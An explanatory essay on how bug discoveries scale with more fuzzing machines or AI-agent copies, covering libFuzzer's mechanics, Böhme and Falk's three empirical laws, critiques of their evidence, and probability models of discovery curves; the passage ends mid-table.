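# Diminishing returns from scaling parallel fuzzing and automated vulnerability search

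## Fuzzers, AI agents and what it means to scale them

Fuzzing is an automated method of testing software. A fuzzer generates many inputs, feeds them to a program and checks for crashes and other faults. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) traces the technique to a 1990 proposal by Miller and colleagues. Today it is used mainly in security. A program that crashes on a malformed image file has often written past the end of a piece of memory, and an attacker who controls the file may be able to use that error to take control of the computer. A vulnerability is a software bug that an attacker can use to break a security property.

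AI agents now look for the same bugs as fuzzers. In this field, an AI agent is a language model that reads code, runs tools and tests its own guesses in a loop. Anyone with enough money can run fuzzers or agents on thousands of machines at once. What the extra machines find depends partly on how each method searches.

### One input through a greybox fuzzer

A greybox fuzzer mutates saved inputs and keeps the results that reach new code. libFuzzer, from the LLVM compiler project, is a convenient example. Its original developers have moved on to a successor, but the manual, LLVM's *libFuzzer*, describes every step.

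Somebody first has to write a harness, which the manual calls a "fuzz target". This is a small program that takes an array of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to the code under test. The harness must tolerate empty, huge and malformed input without exiting. It should also be fast and behave the same way each time, because the fuzzer calls it repeatedly in one process. The manual recommends narrow harnesses, such as one for each file format that a library parses. Adding machines does not test code that no harness calls.

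The fuzzer also works from a corpus, its set of saved inputs, or seeds. For a graphics library these might be a few small PNG, JPG and GIF files. One input then goes through these steps:

1. The fuzzer picks a seed from the corpus, with an element of chance.
2. It mutates the seed: it changes a byte, flips a bit, inserts or erases something, or splices two seeds together.
3. It runs the result through the harness. The compiler has already built counters into the target, and these record coverage, that is, how much of the program's code the inputs have exercised.
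4. If the input has reached code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus as a new seed. Otherwise the fuzzer normally throws it away.
5. If the program crashes, the fuzzer writes the input to disk, so that a developer can replay it, and reports the crash.

A toy example in the manual shows the value of the fourth step. The target crashes only if the input begins with the three characters "HI!", which the code checks one after another. Blind guessing would hit three given bytes about once in 16.8 million tries (256 × 256 × 256). libFuzzer, starting from an empty corpus, saved its 144th, 157th, 1,345th and 1,696th inputs because each had covered something new, and the last progress line before the crash was at input 1,832. An input that starts with H doesn't crash the program, but once it is in the corpus the fuzzer can build on it and look for the I. Coverage was not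 the only guide, because by default libFuzzer also tracks the values that a program compares and uses them to guide its mutations.

Many memory errors do not crash a program immediately, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss them. Developers therefore usually compile the target with a sanitizer, which Google's *Glossary* of fuzzing terms defines as a testing tool that uses instrumentation added at compile time to detect bugs while the program runs. If the program reads past the end of a buffer, for example, the right sanitizer stops it immediately and reports where the read happened.

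A blackbox fuzzer doesn't use coverage. It generates inputs from scratch or mutates valid files, and Google's *Coverage guided vs blackbox fuzzing* notes that its corpus does not grow. On the "HI!" program, it would have to get all three bytes right at once. Google still recommends the method for targets that are large, slow or erratic, and for highly structured input such as JavaScript programs, where a generator that knows the grammar can produce sensible test cases without feedback. Returns are also easier to calculate for a blackbox fuzzer, because nothing that happens during the search changes what it does next. Its chance of hitting a particular bug is the same on every input, whereas a greybox fuzzer's chance changes as its corpus grows.

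A campaign is one continuous period of fuzzing a single target. Campaigns vary widely in length. Shirai and colleagues cite an industry report that gives 30 days as the ideal length, but the continuous fuzzing services they studied typically fuzz a project for about ten minutes a day by default.

### How an AI agent looks for bugs

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) describes a fuzzer and an AI agent that Google runs side by side on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The fuzzer, Fuzzilli, generates JavaScript programs. Many instances of it run continuously, and the first of them usually pick up a change to V8 within a few hours. The agent, BigSleep, runs once a day with a prompt to review the latest code changes and write a proof of concept (a test case that triggers the bug) for any bug it finds. Over six months of 2026, the two systems found similar numbers of vulnerabilities.

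Anthropic used an equally simple setup for its model Claude Mythos Preview. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* describes an isolated container, a copy of the model with access to tools, and a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the source code and forms a hypothesis, for instance that a function doesn't check a length field that an outsider can set. It then tests the hypothesis against the running program. If the test confirms it, the model writes a bug report with a proof of concept. A run is one complete attempt by one agent on one target.

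In the "HI!" program, an agent that reads the function sees the three comparisons and can write the crashing input on its first try, without the intermediate inputs and lucky byte changes a fuzzer needs. But it can also misread code or suspect a flaw that a check elsewhere rules out. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that purely agentic scanners often produce a high rate of false positives, while fuzzing has almost none. Kilian and Ingram were announcing and recommending an addition to Google's fuzzing service, but the contrast follows from the methods themselves, because a fuzzer reports only failures it has already triggered. Requiring an agent to supply a working test case narrows the gap in false positives.

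The time and money spent on each attempt differ just as much. Google recommends fuzz targets that a greybox fuzzer can execute dozens of times per second, and ideally hundreds. An agent spends its time reading and writing text. Kilian and Ingram consider continuous scanning of large codebases with frontier models too expensive for most open-source projects. The V8 comparison has no good figure for cost per bug because, Groß explains, Google has not tuned either system for it.

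### The size of the search today

Fuzzing already ran at industrial scale ten years ago. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) reported that the company's service for open-source projects, then five months old, was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day, or more than 100 million a second. Developers supply the harnesses and build instructions. Google's servers regularly compile and fuzz the project, and automatically report crashes. Each report stays private for 90 days or until a fix arrives.

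The best-known figures for Google's fuzzing date from 2019 and are now out of date. In *Open sourcing ClusterFuzz*, Arya, Chang and colleagues (2019) described a system running on more than 25,000 processor cores that had found over 16,000 bugs in Chrome. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) cited the same figures, but as "more than 25,000 machines" and about 16,000 bugs, and asked how adding machines would affect the number of discoveries. By February 2023, Google had counted about 27,000 bugs in its own products, including Chrome. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page says that, as of May 2025, the service had helped to identify and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 open-source projects. Google has also said that OSS-Fuzz runs on 100,000 virtual machines, but gave no date for that figure.

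The change of wording from cores to machines matters less than it might seem, because Böhme and Falk's paper uses a machine as a unit of speed. Twice as many machines generate twice as many inputs per minute, whatever the hardware.

AI agents have found large numbers of bugs much faster. Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in a few weeks with Claude Mythos Preview. In *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*, Paganini (2026) reports that Google used AI models to help search for bugs and fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 combined.

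To measure what another machine or copy of a model adds, one has to keep the code and the search method fixed and vary only the effort. None of the totals above comes from such a comparison. OSS-Fuzz grew from 47 projects in May 2017 to about 1,000 eight years later, so the amount of code grew along with the amount of searching, and developers kept adding new bugs. The jump at Chrome came with a new kind of search, which may have found bugs that no amount of the old kind would have reached.

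### Finding sooner and finding more

Even with everything else fixed, "does it scale?" can mean either how much sooner more machines find the same bugs or how many more bugs they find in the same time. People who run fuzzers care about both, and the answers can differ widely.

Böhme and Falk illustrate the difference with baseball cards. To take a small example, suppose a set has 100 different cards, all equally common. After ten days, a collector who buys ten random cards a day has bought 100 cards and holds, on average, about 63 different ones. A second collector, who buys twenty a day, reaches 63 in five days, so doubling the spending doubles the speed. But after ten days she has about 87, only about two dozen more than the first collector for twice the money. A third collector, who buys forty a day, reaches 63 in two and a half days and has about 98 after ten, only about a dozen more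 than the second.

Most real sets also contain rare cards, so the gains from buying more packs depend on how many cards are rare and how rare they are. The same is true of bugs. Almost any input will expose some of them, but others need a combination that a fuzzer produces once in billions of tries. A bug's detection probability is the chance that one input, or one run of an AI agent, exposes it.

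The discovery curve plots the expected number of distinct bugs against effort. If coordinating the machines adds no overhead, effort is the number of machines multiplied by time, so ten machines running for one day reach the same point on the curve as one machine running for ten days. Doubling the machines therefore halves the time to any point already known to be reachable, whatever the curve's shape. How many bugs lie beyond that point depends on the shape, which can only be determined by measurement. For two widely used fuzzers, Böhme and Falk found the curve so flat that each additional bug required multiplying the number of machines.

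Which question matters depends on who is searching, and for what. A developer who wants to catch a new bug before release cares about speed, and Arya and colleagues reported that ClusterFuzz often detected a bug within hours of its introduction. The other question matters for security against a better-equipped attacker. Böhme and Falk imagine a defender who has fixed every bug that a large fuzzing effort found in a month. An attacker then runs the same fuzzer for a month on twice as many machines, or a hundred times as many. They ask how many critical bugs the attacker would find that the defender did not.

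This second question is pressing for AI models because they are so easy to copy. Training a capable model takes a lot of time and money, but running another copy takes only computing power. A company or government with ten times the compute can have ten times as many copies search the same operating system or browser. If the discovery curve keeps climbing steeply, those copies find new vulnerabilities at a steady rate, and the side with more hardware has a large advantage. If the curve flattens early, most of the additional copies find vulnerabilities that others have already found. The search finishes sooner, and after that the owner would do better to point the copies at different code.

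Which curve applies is not obvious in advance. Copies of one model share the same training and may share the same blind spots, and a bug that the model cannot recognise at all has a detection probability of zero for every copy. Runs on the same code still differ, because language models choose their words partly at random and an early choice can send a run into a different part of the program. Unlike the card collector, an agent can also read what another has found and search elsewhere. The number of new bugs the thousandth copy finds therefore depends on how alike the runs are and on how detection probabilities vary across the remaining bugs.

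## How many more bugs more machines find

Böhme and Falk made the main attempt so far to measure how discoveries grow with the number of machines. They fuzzed almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, and found three regularities that they call empirical laws. The laws apply to anything countable that a fuzzer can discover, such as bugs or branches in the code. Most of the data is on coverage. There is less evidence on bugs, and the way they counted bugs limits what anyone can conclude from the laws about a single program.

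### The runs and the rescaling

They used three sets of programs:

| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of one run | Runs per program | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz | libFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 | Campaigns that crashed, coverage |
| 25 from Google's Fuzzer Test Suite | libFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 | Vulnerabilities, coverage |
| 6 other open-source programs | AFL | 96 hours (90 days for libxml2) | 10 | Saved inputs, coverage |

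AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) is a greybox fuzzer like libFuzzer, but it runs a whole program from the command line and needs no special harness. Google uses the Fuzzer Test Suite to compare fuzzers. The suite contains widely used libraries such as libpng, OpenSSL and SQLite, each with at least one known vulnerability. A fuzzer may need weeks to find some of these vulnerabilities.

For coverage, libFuzzer reports edges, which are jumps from one piece of code to the next, and features, which also reflect how often an input makes the same jump. AFL reports the number of inputs it has saved and its map coverage, which is the share of a memory table filled as inputs reach new branches. Ten 90-day runs on libxml2, a library that reads XML files, account for about 60% of the total processor time.

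Böhme and Falk simulated the effect of more machines by dividing every time stamp in the record of each run by the number of machines. If libFuzzer crashed a program after 64 minutes, they treated this as a crash after one minute on 64 machines, or after eight minutes on eight. The method assumes that many machines behave like one very fast machine, so coordination takes no time and every machine can immediately use an input that another has saved. They call their analysis optimistic because any overhead would make each discovery take more machine time.

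### The three laws

According to the first law, exponentially more machines find only linearly more. If M is the number of machines and the time budget stays fixed, then

extra finds ≈ a × log₂ M

where a is the number of finds that each doubling adds. Going from one machine to two adds as much as going from 128 to 256.

On the Fuzzer Test Suite with a budget of one minute, the average number of vulnerabilities found across all 25 programs rose by roughly eight between one machine and 256, or about one for each doubling. A straight line through the results, plotted against the logarithm of the number of machines, had an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of 98.56%. With a budget of eight minutes and up to 32 machines, R² was 97.26%. For the OSS-Fuzz programs taken together, it was 98.83% for crashing campaigns, 99.87% for features and 99.60% for edges. For individual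 programs in the test suite, it averaged 98.1% for features and 96.9% for edges.

These high R² values are weaker support for a logarithm than they look. Each point on a cumulative curve includes all the finds before it, so a smooth rise is almost guaranteed. The OSS-Fuzz results also cover only three doublings, from one machine to eight, and other curves look nearly straight over that range too. If finds grew with the square root of the number of machines, four times the machines would find twice as much, and a large fleet would find far more than under logarithmic growth. Yet from one machine to eight, that square-root curve would fit the logarithmic line with an R² of about 98%. From one machine to 256, its R² would be just under 90%, so the 98.56% for vulnerabilities does favour a logarithm, but it comes from only 25 programs.

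The second law is that the time needed to make the same discoveries is inversely proportional to the number of machines. One machine took 5 hours and 55 minutes to crash 166 of the OSS-Fuzz campaigns, and 512 machines would do it in under a minute. For the vulnerabilities in the test suite, the time fell from 5 hours and 40 minutes to under a minute.

The third law concerns the chance of finding a particular bug. Böhme and Falk set a budget of 20 seconds and estimated this chance as the share of runs that had found the bug by the equivalent time. The chance follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number of machines. It stays near zero, climbs steeply around the number of machines expected to find the bug, and then levels off near 100%. While the chance is still small, doubling the number of machines roughly doubles it.

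The steep part of the S-curve comes at very different points for different bugs. All 20 runs found the vulnerability in c-ares, a networking library, within 20 seconds on one machine. No run found those in the libraries harfbuzz and lcms, even with the equivalent of 1,024 machines. Twenty failures are still compatible with a chance of up to about 14% per run, so they don't show that a bug is out of reach. When Böhme and Falk added up the S-curves for the separate vulnerabilities, the result was the nearly straight line of the first law. The sum is nearly straight only if the steep parts are spread fairly evenly along the logarithmic scale, which depends on how detection probabilities vary from bug to bug.

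The first law also affects how to compare fuzzers. Suppose each doubling of machines adds 500 edges, and a new fuzzer reaches 250 edges more than an old one in the same time. The old fuzzer would need about 1.4 times as many machines to match it, even though 250 edges is a small difference beside a total of 20,000. Böhme and Falk therefore recommend comparing how long fuzzers take to find the same bugs or reach the same coverage.

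### Programs that did not follow the line

The AFL results fit less well. In three of the six programs, the number of saved inputs rose in line with the first law, with an R² above 97%. In the other three it rose more slowly, so each doubling of machines added less than the one before. Most of the map-coverage curves also flattened, and the worst fit had an R² of 73%. On Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic, 64 machines reached no more map coverage in 45 minutes than eight did. This means that in the actual runs, AFL gained no map coverage on Wireshark between the sixth hour and the forty-eighth.

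Böhme and Falk allowed for such cases in the first law, under which a fuzzer with exponentially more machines discovers linearly more "or less". The law is therefore an upper limit on returns, and slow growth cannot count against it. Returns can fall well below a fixed gain per doubling of machines, as they did for Wireshark.

libxml2 was the exception in the other direction. Its map coverage suddenly rose faster than the line. To investigate, they let AFL continue for 90 days, the equivalent of 45 minutes on 2,880 machines. The longer record had two straight stretches with a change of slope between them, each with an R² above 99%. They do not explain the change. One possible cause is that AFL eventually saved an input that got past a check and opened up a large part of the program. Whatever the cause, a forecast based only on the first stretch would have been wrong. A line that has stayed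 straight for several doublings can still bend at the next one.

### What follows from dividing the time stamps

The rescaling makes the second law true by construction. Dividing all the time stamps by 512 turns six hours into 42 seconds, whatever the fuzzer found and in whatever order, so no result could have contradicted the law. The law describes independent blackbox fuzzers well, because they lose nothing by working separately. For greybox fuzzers it is a best case. When Böhme and Falk ran up to 32 fuzzers in parallel, the outcome depended heavily on whether the fuzzers shared their saved inputs.

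The evidence for the first law comes from runs in which each doubling of the time spent on a program added about the same number of finds. Extending this result from time to machines requires assuming that the machines coordinate perfectly. If they don't, they find fewer bugs than the law predicts, so the assumption does not make the law too pessimistic about adding machines.

The rescaling also makes the evidence look more varied than it is. A one-minute campaign on 256 machines and an eight-minute campaign on 32 both correspond to 256 minutes on one machine. The two vulnerability results, 98.56% and 97.26%, come from the same 256 minutes of the same runs, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

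Most of the data cover six hours of fuzzing, and the longest runs, on a single program, lasted 90 days. The paper's opening example of Google and an attacker with millions of machines requires extending the line far beyond these data. The slope change in libxml2 and the standstill in Wireshark appeared only in runs longer than six hours.

### At most one bug per program

The vulnerability counts do not measure how many bugs a search will find in a single program, which is what someone attacking or defending a particular browser wants to know. Each program in the test suite stands for one known vulnerability, and libFuzzer by default ends a campaign at the first crash, so a program adds at most one to the total, however many bugs it contains. The counts of crashing campaigns on OSS-Fuzz have the same limitation.

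The shape of the curve then depends on how the time to the first crash varies between programs. If one program takes a minute to crash, another two minutes and another four, the number of programs crashed rises linearly with the logarithm of effort. Google assembled the test suite to compare fuzzers, and a suite for that purpose is most useful if its programs range from easy to very hard. The choice of programs may therefore partly explain the linear trend.

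Within one program, the curve could be steeper or flatter. If a program had 50 bugs about equally hard to find, a fuzzer would find few of them at first and then most of them within a few doublings. If fuzzing could reach only three bugs, all of them easy, more machines would find nothing new once those were found. The study's only evidence from within single programs is coverage, which mostly supports a logarithmic curve or a flatter one. A fuzzer cannot find a bug in code it never runs, so coverage limits discovery. But running a faulty line often doesn't trigger the fault. The input may also need to supply one unusual value, and a fuzzer can run the line thousands of times before producing it.

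Counting the bugs in one program is possible but laborious. The software-engineering blog The Shape of Code (2023) describes data from eight fuzzers on JasPer, a program for JPEG 2000 images. The fuzzers exposed 77 distinct coding mistakes in more than 15,000 runs. The researchers did not fix mistakes as they found them, so the fuzzers kept running into the same ones. These repeats waste processor time, and because many fuzzers end a run when the program crashes, easy bugs can hide harder ones. A developer who fixes each bug before continuing would get a different curve of bugs found from the same machines.

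### Starting without a corpus

Maintainers of OSS-Fuzz projects usually supply a starting corpus of inputs. Böhme and Falk found that with these inputs, libFuzzer often stopped finding new features soon after it started. That left little to measure, so they removed the starting corpora from all 263 programs.

Their curves for OSS-Fuzz therefore describe a search that starts from nothing and spends much of its time on code that the maintainers' inputs already reached. This is consistent with a logarithmic curve. Suppose a corpus contains the results of 1,000 hours of earlier fuzzing. Six more hours raise the total effort by 0.6%, less than a hundredth of a doubling, so a logarithmic curve predicts almost nothing new. A full doubling would take another 1,000 hours. It would be a mistake to apply the slope from the first six hours to software that Google has fuzzed for years, because there "twice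 the machines" has to mean twice all the effort so far.

The choice of programs may also have smoothed the curves. Of the 1,326 executable programs then in OSS-Fuzz, Böhme and Falk selected 263 that ran more than 1,000 inputs a second and neither crashed nor stopped yielding new coverage within the first few minutes. These criteria excluded programs with the easiest bugs and programs whose curves flatten almost at once, leaving those most likely to produce finds steadily over six hours.

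For coverage on the test suite, they also dropped every program in which more than 15% of runs crashed, since libFuzzer stops recording coverage when it stops running. That left 13 of the 25 programs. The crashes would have made the coverage curves level off for a reason unrelated to how hard it was to reach new code. However, the exclusion means that the coverage results provide little evidence about the programs in which libFuzzer found bugs most reliably.

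### Longer runs and other fuzzers

Böhme and Falk published their data and scripts in June 2020 and asked others to test the laws on more fuzzers and programming languages. Several later studies test parts of the laws, but none counts bugs while adding real machines.

The closest thing to a replication is a seven-day experiment by Liyanage and colleagues. Shirai and colleagues report that coverage in that experiment grew roughly with the logarithm of time. Seven days is 28 times as long as the libFuzzer runs, so the result extends the first law to much longer runs, but only for coverage.

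*The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, by Zhang, Malmain and colleagues, offers indirect support for a logarithmic relationship between coverage and the number of inputs tried. Across repeated runs of the same fuzzer, the number of inputs varied far more than coverage did, as expected if the relationship is logarithmic. For example, if each doubling of inputs adds 2% to coverage, a run with a quarter fewer inputs loses about 0.4 of a doubling, which lowers its coverage by less than 1%. Zhang and colleagues cite Böhme and Falk's logarithmic relationship as their explanation but do not fit the curve themselves, and their figures for inputs and coverage come from experiments four years apart.

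*Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) reports a less regular pattern for bugs within one program. Its experiments ran several fuzzers for 72 hours and recorded bugs and coverage every hour from the sixth hour on. On libhtp, which parses web traffic, and poppler, which displays PDF files, the fuzzers Honggfuzz and AFL++ (a successor to AFL) kept finding bugs while others plateaued earlier. Coverage stayed largely flat even as the bug measures kept changing.

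That last result matters for the 2020 study, because coverage was its only evidence from inside a program. If fuzzers go on finding bugs in code they covered long ago, a flat coverage curve does not mean that the bugs have run out. Wireshark's lack of coverage growth between eight and 64 machines, for instance, would not show that those machines found no bugs. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wei and colleagues in which more than half of the bugs appeared in the late stages of fuzzing, when coverage hardly grew.

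The logarithm is also not the only curve that researchers have used. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate of discovery as a power of time:

R(t) = C × t^(−α)

Here R is the number of new vulnerabilities per unit of time, C is a constant, and α sets how quickly the rate falls. If α is 1, the total grows with the logarithm of time, as in the first law. If α is greater than 1, the total approaches a fixed limit. If α is less than 1, it grows faster than a logarithm. With α at 0.8, a 256-fold increase in effort would triple the total, and another 256-fold increase would triple it again. Under the first law, the second increase would add only as many bugs as the first.

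The model's constant comes from fuzzing data in which 4,000 crashes were reduced to 363 distinct bugs. Those data help set the curve's height but do not test its shape. The difference between 0.8 and 1 is small over a few doublings but very large over twenty, so the short ranges in the 2020 study cannot show what a very large search would find.

### How noisy bug counts are

Chance would affect even a long experiment within single programs, because bugs are rare and two identical campaigns can find different ones. Counting bugs also takes judgement. In one large data set that Madadi and colleagues reused, an automatic procedure had reduced thousands of crash reports to 409 groups. People then reviewed the groups by hand and identified 235 distinct bugs, which meant the automatic count was 74% too high.

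Madadi and colleagues measured how far such counts depend on the choice of programs. They took results from FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, and made their own runs on Magma, a suite into which its developers had put 138 previously discovered bugs. Each fuzzer ran 20 times for 23 hours on each target. They then split the targets at random into two halves, ranked the fuzzers separately on each half, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. They repeated this for up to 10,000 splits and took the average:

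| How they ranked the fuzzers | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| By bugs, half the targets against the other half | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| By coverage, half the targets against the other half | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| By bugs, one target against another | 0.07 | 0.18 |

On FuzzBench, ranking fuzzers by the bugs they found in one target barely predicted their ranking on another. Coverage on half of the targets predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bug counts did (agreement of 0.63 versus 0.37). On Magma, coverage and bug counts predicted the ranking about equally well.

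These figures concern the ranking of fuzzers, and nobody has done the same calculation for the slope of a discovery curve. But the noise comes from having a small number of bugs spread unevenly over programs, which is also true of the 25 vulnerabilities in the Fuzzer Test Suite. Böhme and Falk's 20 repetitions average out the luck of individual runs but not the effect of which programs were chosen, and a different set of programs might give a noticeably different number of finds per doubling. The OSS-Fuzz results depend less on the choice of programs because they average over 263 of them, though each had only four runs.

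Repeated runs of a fuzzer on the same program can vary surprisingly widely by chance. Zhang and colleagues ran AFL++ on the database library SQLite 58 times, for 23 hours each, with the same settings. The slowest run tried 77 million inputs and the fastest tried 1,606 million, almost 21 times as many, which in Böhme and Falk's unit is the output of about 21 machines. Fixing the fuzzer's random choices did not remove the variation, because tiny differences in timing or in the recorded coverage still led AFL++ to pick different seeds, after which the runs diverged.

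Coverage varied less, and in most cases its typical deviation was below 10% of the average. That was still enough to change which fuzzer ranked higher. In archived FuzzBench experiments on curl, a data-transfer tool, Honggfuzz beat AFL++ on 25 May 2021 and lost to it four days later, with the same versions of both. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 20 repetitions are enough to tell two fuzzers apart in only about 55% of cases.

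The AFL results in the 2020 study come from ten repetitions on each of six programs. If individual runs differ by a few percent, a curve that rises by that much with each doubling is hard to tell from one that has stopped rising. The departures from the first law in single programs are therefore less certain than the average trend, and one program's curve is a poor basis for predicting another's.

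## Why each further bug costs more

The nearly straight line in the 2020 data follows from a short probability calculation, provided that bugs differ in a particular way in how hard they are to find. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapted the underlying model from ecology. Biologists surveying rain forest insects can catch only a limited number and want to know how many species they have missed. A few common species fill the traps on the first day, while most species are rare. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to a caught insect and each bug to a species.

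### The expected number of bugs

Suppose every input exposes bug i with the same detection probability p_i, whatever the earlier inputs did. One input misses the bug with probability 1 − p_i, and n inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p_i)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore 1 − (1 − p_i)^n. Adding up these chances for all the bugs in the program gives the discovery curve:

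S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

In the time one machine takes to try n inputs, M machines try M × n, so they find S(Mn) bugs on average.

For example, a program might have three bugs, where each input has a 1 in 100 chance of exposing the first, a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the second and a 1 in a million chance of exposing the third. After 10,000 inputs, the fuzzer has almost certainly found the first bug. It has a 63% chance of having found the second and a 1% chance of having found the third, so S, the expected number of bugs found, is about 1.64. Another 10,000 inputs raise S to 1.88, a gain of only 0.24 bugs for the same amount of work.

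An input finds a new bug only if every earlier input missed that bug. If p_i is the probability that an input exposes bug i, then after n inputs the expected number of new bugs from the next one is the sum of p_i × (1 − p_i)^n over all bugs. Each term shrinks as n grows, so each input finds fewer new bugs on average than the one before. The detection probabilities determine only how fast the returns fall. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) derives the same result for balls that land at random in boxes of different sizes, where the boxes correspond to bugs and the balls to inputs.

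The formula requires the inputs, but not the bugs, to be independent of each other, and one input may expose several bugs. It also assumes that no bug hides another and that the fuzzer continues after a crash, which libFuzzer doesn't do by default.

### One bug

For a single bug with a detection probability of one in a million, the formula gives these chances:

| Inputs | Chance of having found the bug | Percentage points added by the last doubling |
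|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 12% | 6 |
| 250,000 | 22% | 10 |
| 500,000 | 39% | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 24 |
| 2,000,000 | 86% | 23 |
| 4,000,000 | 98% | 12 |
| 8,000,000 | 99.97% | 2 |

These chances form the S-curve of the third law when each step along the chart's horizontal axis doubles the number of inputs. The S shape comes from this logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis, the curve is steepest at the start and flattens from there.

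The S-curve is steepest at 1/p inputs, here one million, when the expected number of hits on the bug is one. For a small p, the chance of discovery is very close to 1 − e^(−np). The slope of this curve against the natural logarithm of n is np × e^(−np), which is largest when np equals 1. The chance of discovery is then 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Böhme and Falk calculate the same inflection point for the number of machines. Well beyond this point, most additional inputs that hit the bug only find it again.

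### Many bugs, spread evenly

We can sort a program's bugs into classes by difficulty. The first class contains bugs with detection probabilities between 1/2 and 1/4, the second contains those between 1/4 and 1/8, and so on. We assume that each class contains k bugs.

After n inputs, the fuzzer has found nearly all the bugs in the classes well above 1/n, some of those in the few classes around 1/n, and almost none in the classes well below. Doubling the number of inputs shifts this pattern down by one class, for a net gain of one complete class, or k bugs. Each further doubling also adds k bugs, so the number of bugs found grows linearly with log n.

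The same reasoning works when the classes differ in size. For large n, the general formula of Gnedin and colleagues amounts to

S(2n) − S(n) ≈ ∫ B(x) × n × e^(−nx) dx

where B(x) is the number of bugs with detection probabilities between x/2 and x. The factor n × e^(−nx) is a set of weights that add up to one. A doubling therefore finds a weighted average of the class sizes, and nearly all the weight falls on classes no easier than a few times 1/n. If every class contains k bugs, the average is k.

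Böhme and Falk tested the idea in a simulation with up to 1,000 bugs. For each bug they drew a random number X between 0 and 32 and set the chance that one machine finds the bug in one campaign to 2^(−X). The easiest bugs are then almost certain finds, and the hardest have a chance of about one in 4.3 billion. With 1,000 bugs spread over 32 halvings, each class contains about 31. The expected results follow from the formula:

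| Machines | Expected number of bugs found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 |
| 2 | 68 |
| 4 | 94 |
| 8 | 123 |
| 16 | 152 |
| 1,024 | 339 |
| 1,048,576 | 651 |

The first doubling adds only about 23 bugs, because the probability of finding a bug can't exceed 1, which cuts off the top of the scale. From 16 machines on, each doubling adds about 31 bugs, until the number of machines reaches the billions and the bugs run out.

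In this example, the second machine adds 45/2 bugs, the third 45/3, and the hundredth 45/100. The ten-thousandth machine has about a 1 in 220 chance of finding a new bug.

An "exponential cost" here means that each further bug requires the same percentage increase in machines. In the example, where each doubling adds 31 bugs, one more bug requires about 2.2% more machines, which is 22 for someone with 1,000 machines and 22,000 for someone with a million. Each new bug requires twice the machines only when a doubling adds a single bug, as it roughly did for the 25 programs of the Fuzzer Test Suite taken together.

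The simulation shows that an even spread of bug probabilities on a logarithmic scale would be enough to produce the first law, but Böhme and Falk say it does not prove the law. They call this spread a "power law", which can mislead because the term usually describes probabilities that shrink as a power of the bug's rank. Those shrink much more slowly and lead to a different discovery curve. In the simulation, the probabilities shrink by a constant factor from one bug to the next. Böhme and Falk describe each bug as about half as likely as the one before it, but a range of 32 halvings would then hold only about 32 bugs. With 1,000 bugs in that range, each is on average only about 2% less likely than the next easier one.

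### Few bugs, equal bugs and clusters

The logarithmic relationship depends on a program having many bugs that vary widely in difficulty. One of two exceptions Böhme and Falk name is a program with a single bug left. If one machine has a 0.1% chance of finding it, 100 machines have a 9.5% chance, so each added machine raises the chance by nearly as much as the first. Someone looking for one particular flaw therefore gets almost proportional returns until discovery becomes likely.

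The other case is a set of equally likely bugs. Suppose a program has 50 bugs and one machine has a 1% chance of finding each of them in a campaign. Going from 64 machines to 128 raises the expected number found from 24 to 36. Going from 512 to 1,024 adds only about 0.3, because hardly any bugs are left. The gain from each doubling rises to a peak, which Gnedin and colleagues show is never more than a quarter of the bugs, and then falls toward zero.

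Böhme and Falk also tried spreading the chances of discovery evenly between 0 and 1, without the logarithmic scale. One machine then finds half of the bugs and ten find 91%. They rejected this spread as unrealistic because such a small increase in machines would find most of the bugs.

Bugs can also cluster by difficulty. Suppose each input has a one in a thousand chance of triggering each of ten bugs and a one in a billion chance of triggering each of a hundred others, with no bugs in between. The fuzzer will have found about ten bugs after 10,000 inputs, still about ten after a million, 11 after ten million, and 73 after a billion. Going from 10,000 inputs to a million therefore finds almost nothing, while the same hundredfold increase from ten million to a billion finds about 60 bugs. Gnedin and colleagues give examples, one of them from Karlin, in which the number of finds per doubling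 of effort keeps swinging between almost zero and ever higher peaks. A flat stretch in a discovery curve thus shows only that few bugs are near the current level of difficulty, and many harder ones may remain.

### A heavier tail

If rare bugs are much more numerous than common ones, the returns hold up better. Suppose the number of bugs with a detection probability above p is

C × p^(−b)

where C is a constant and b lies between 0 and 1. With b = 0.5, for example, 1,000 bugs might have probabilities above one in a million, and 2,000 would then have probabilities above one in four million. Each class is about 1.4 times as large as the next easier one.

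After n inputs, a fuzzer has found most of the bugs with probabilities above 1/n and few of the others. The number above 1/n is C × n^b, so the finds should grow at about that rate. The exact result, which Gnedin and colleagues take over from work that Karlin published in 1967, is

S(n) ≈ Γ(1 − b) × C × n^b

The factor Γ(1 − b), where Γ is the gamma function, does not depend on n and is about 1.77 when b is 0.5. It corrects the rough argument, mainly by accounting for the rarer bugs that the fuzzer finds by luck.

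With b = 0.5, this is the square-root curve from the previous section, on which four times the effort doubles the finds. Suppose two searches have each found 100 bugs, and the next doubling of effort will bring each of them 41 more. One follows the logarithm and the other the square root:

| Effort so far, multiplied by | Bugs found, logarithm | Bugs found, square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
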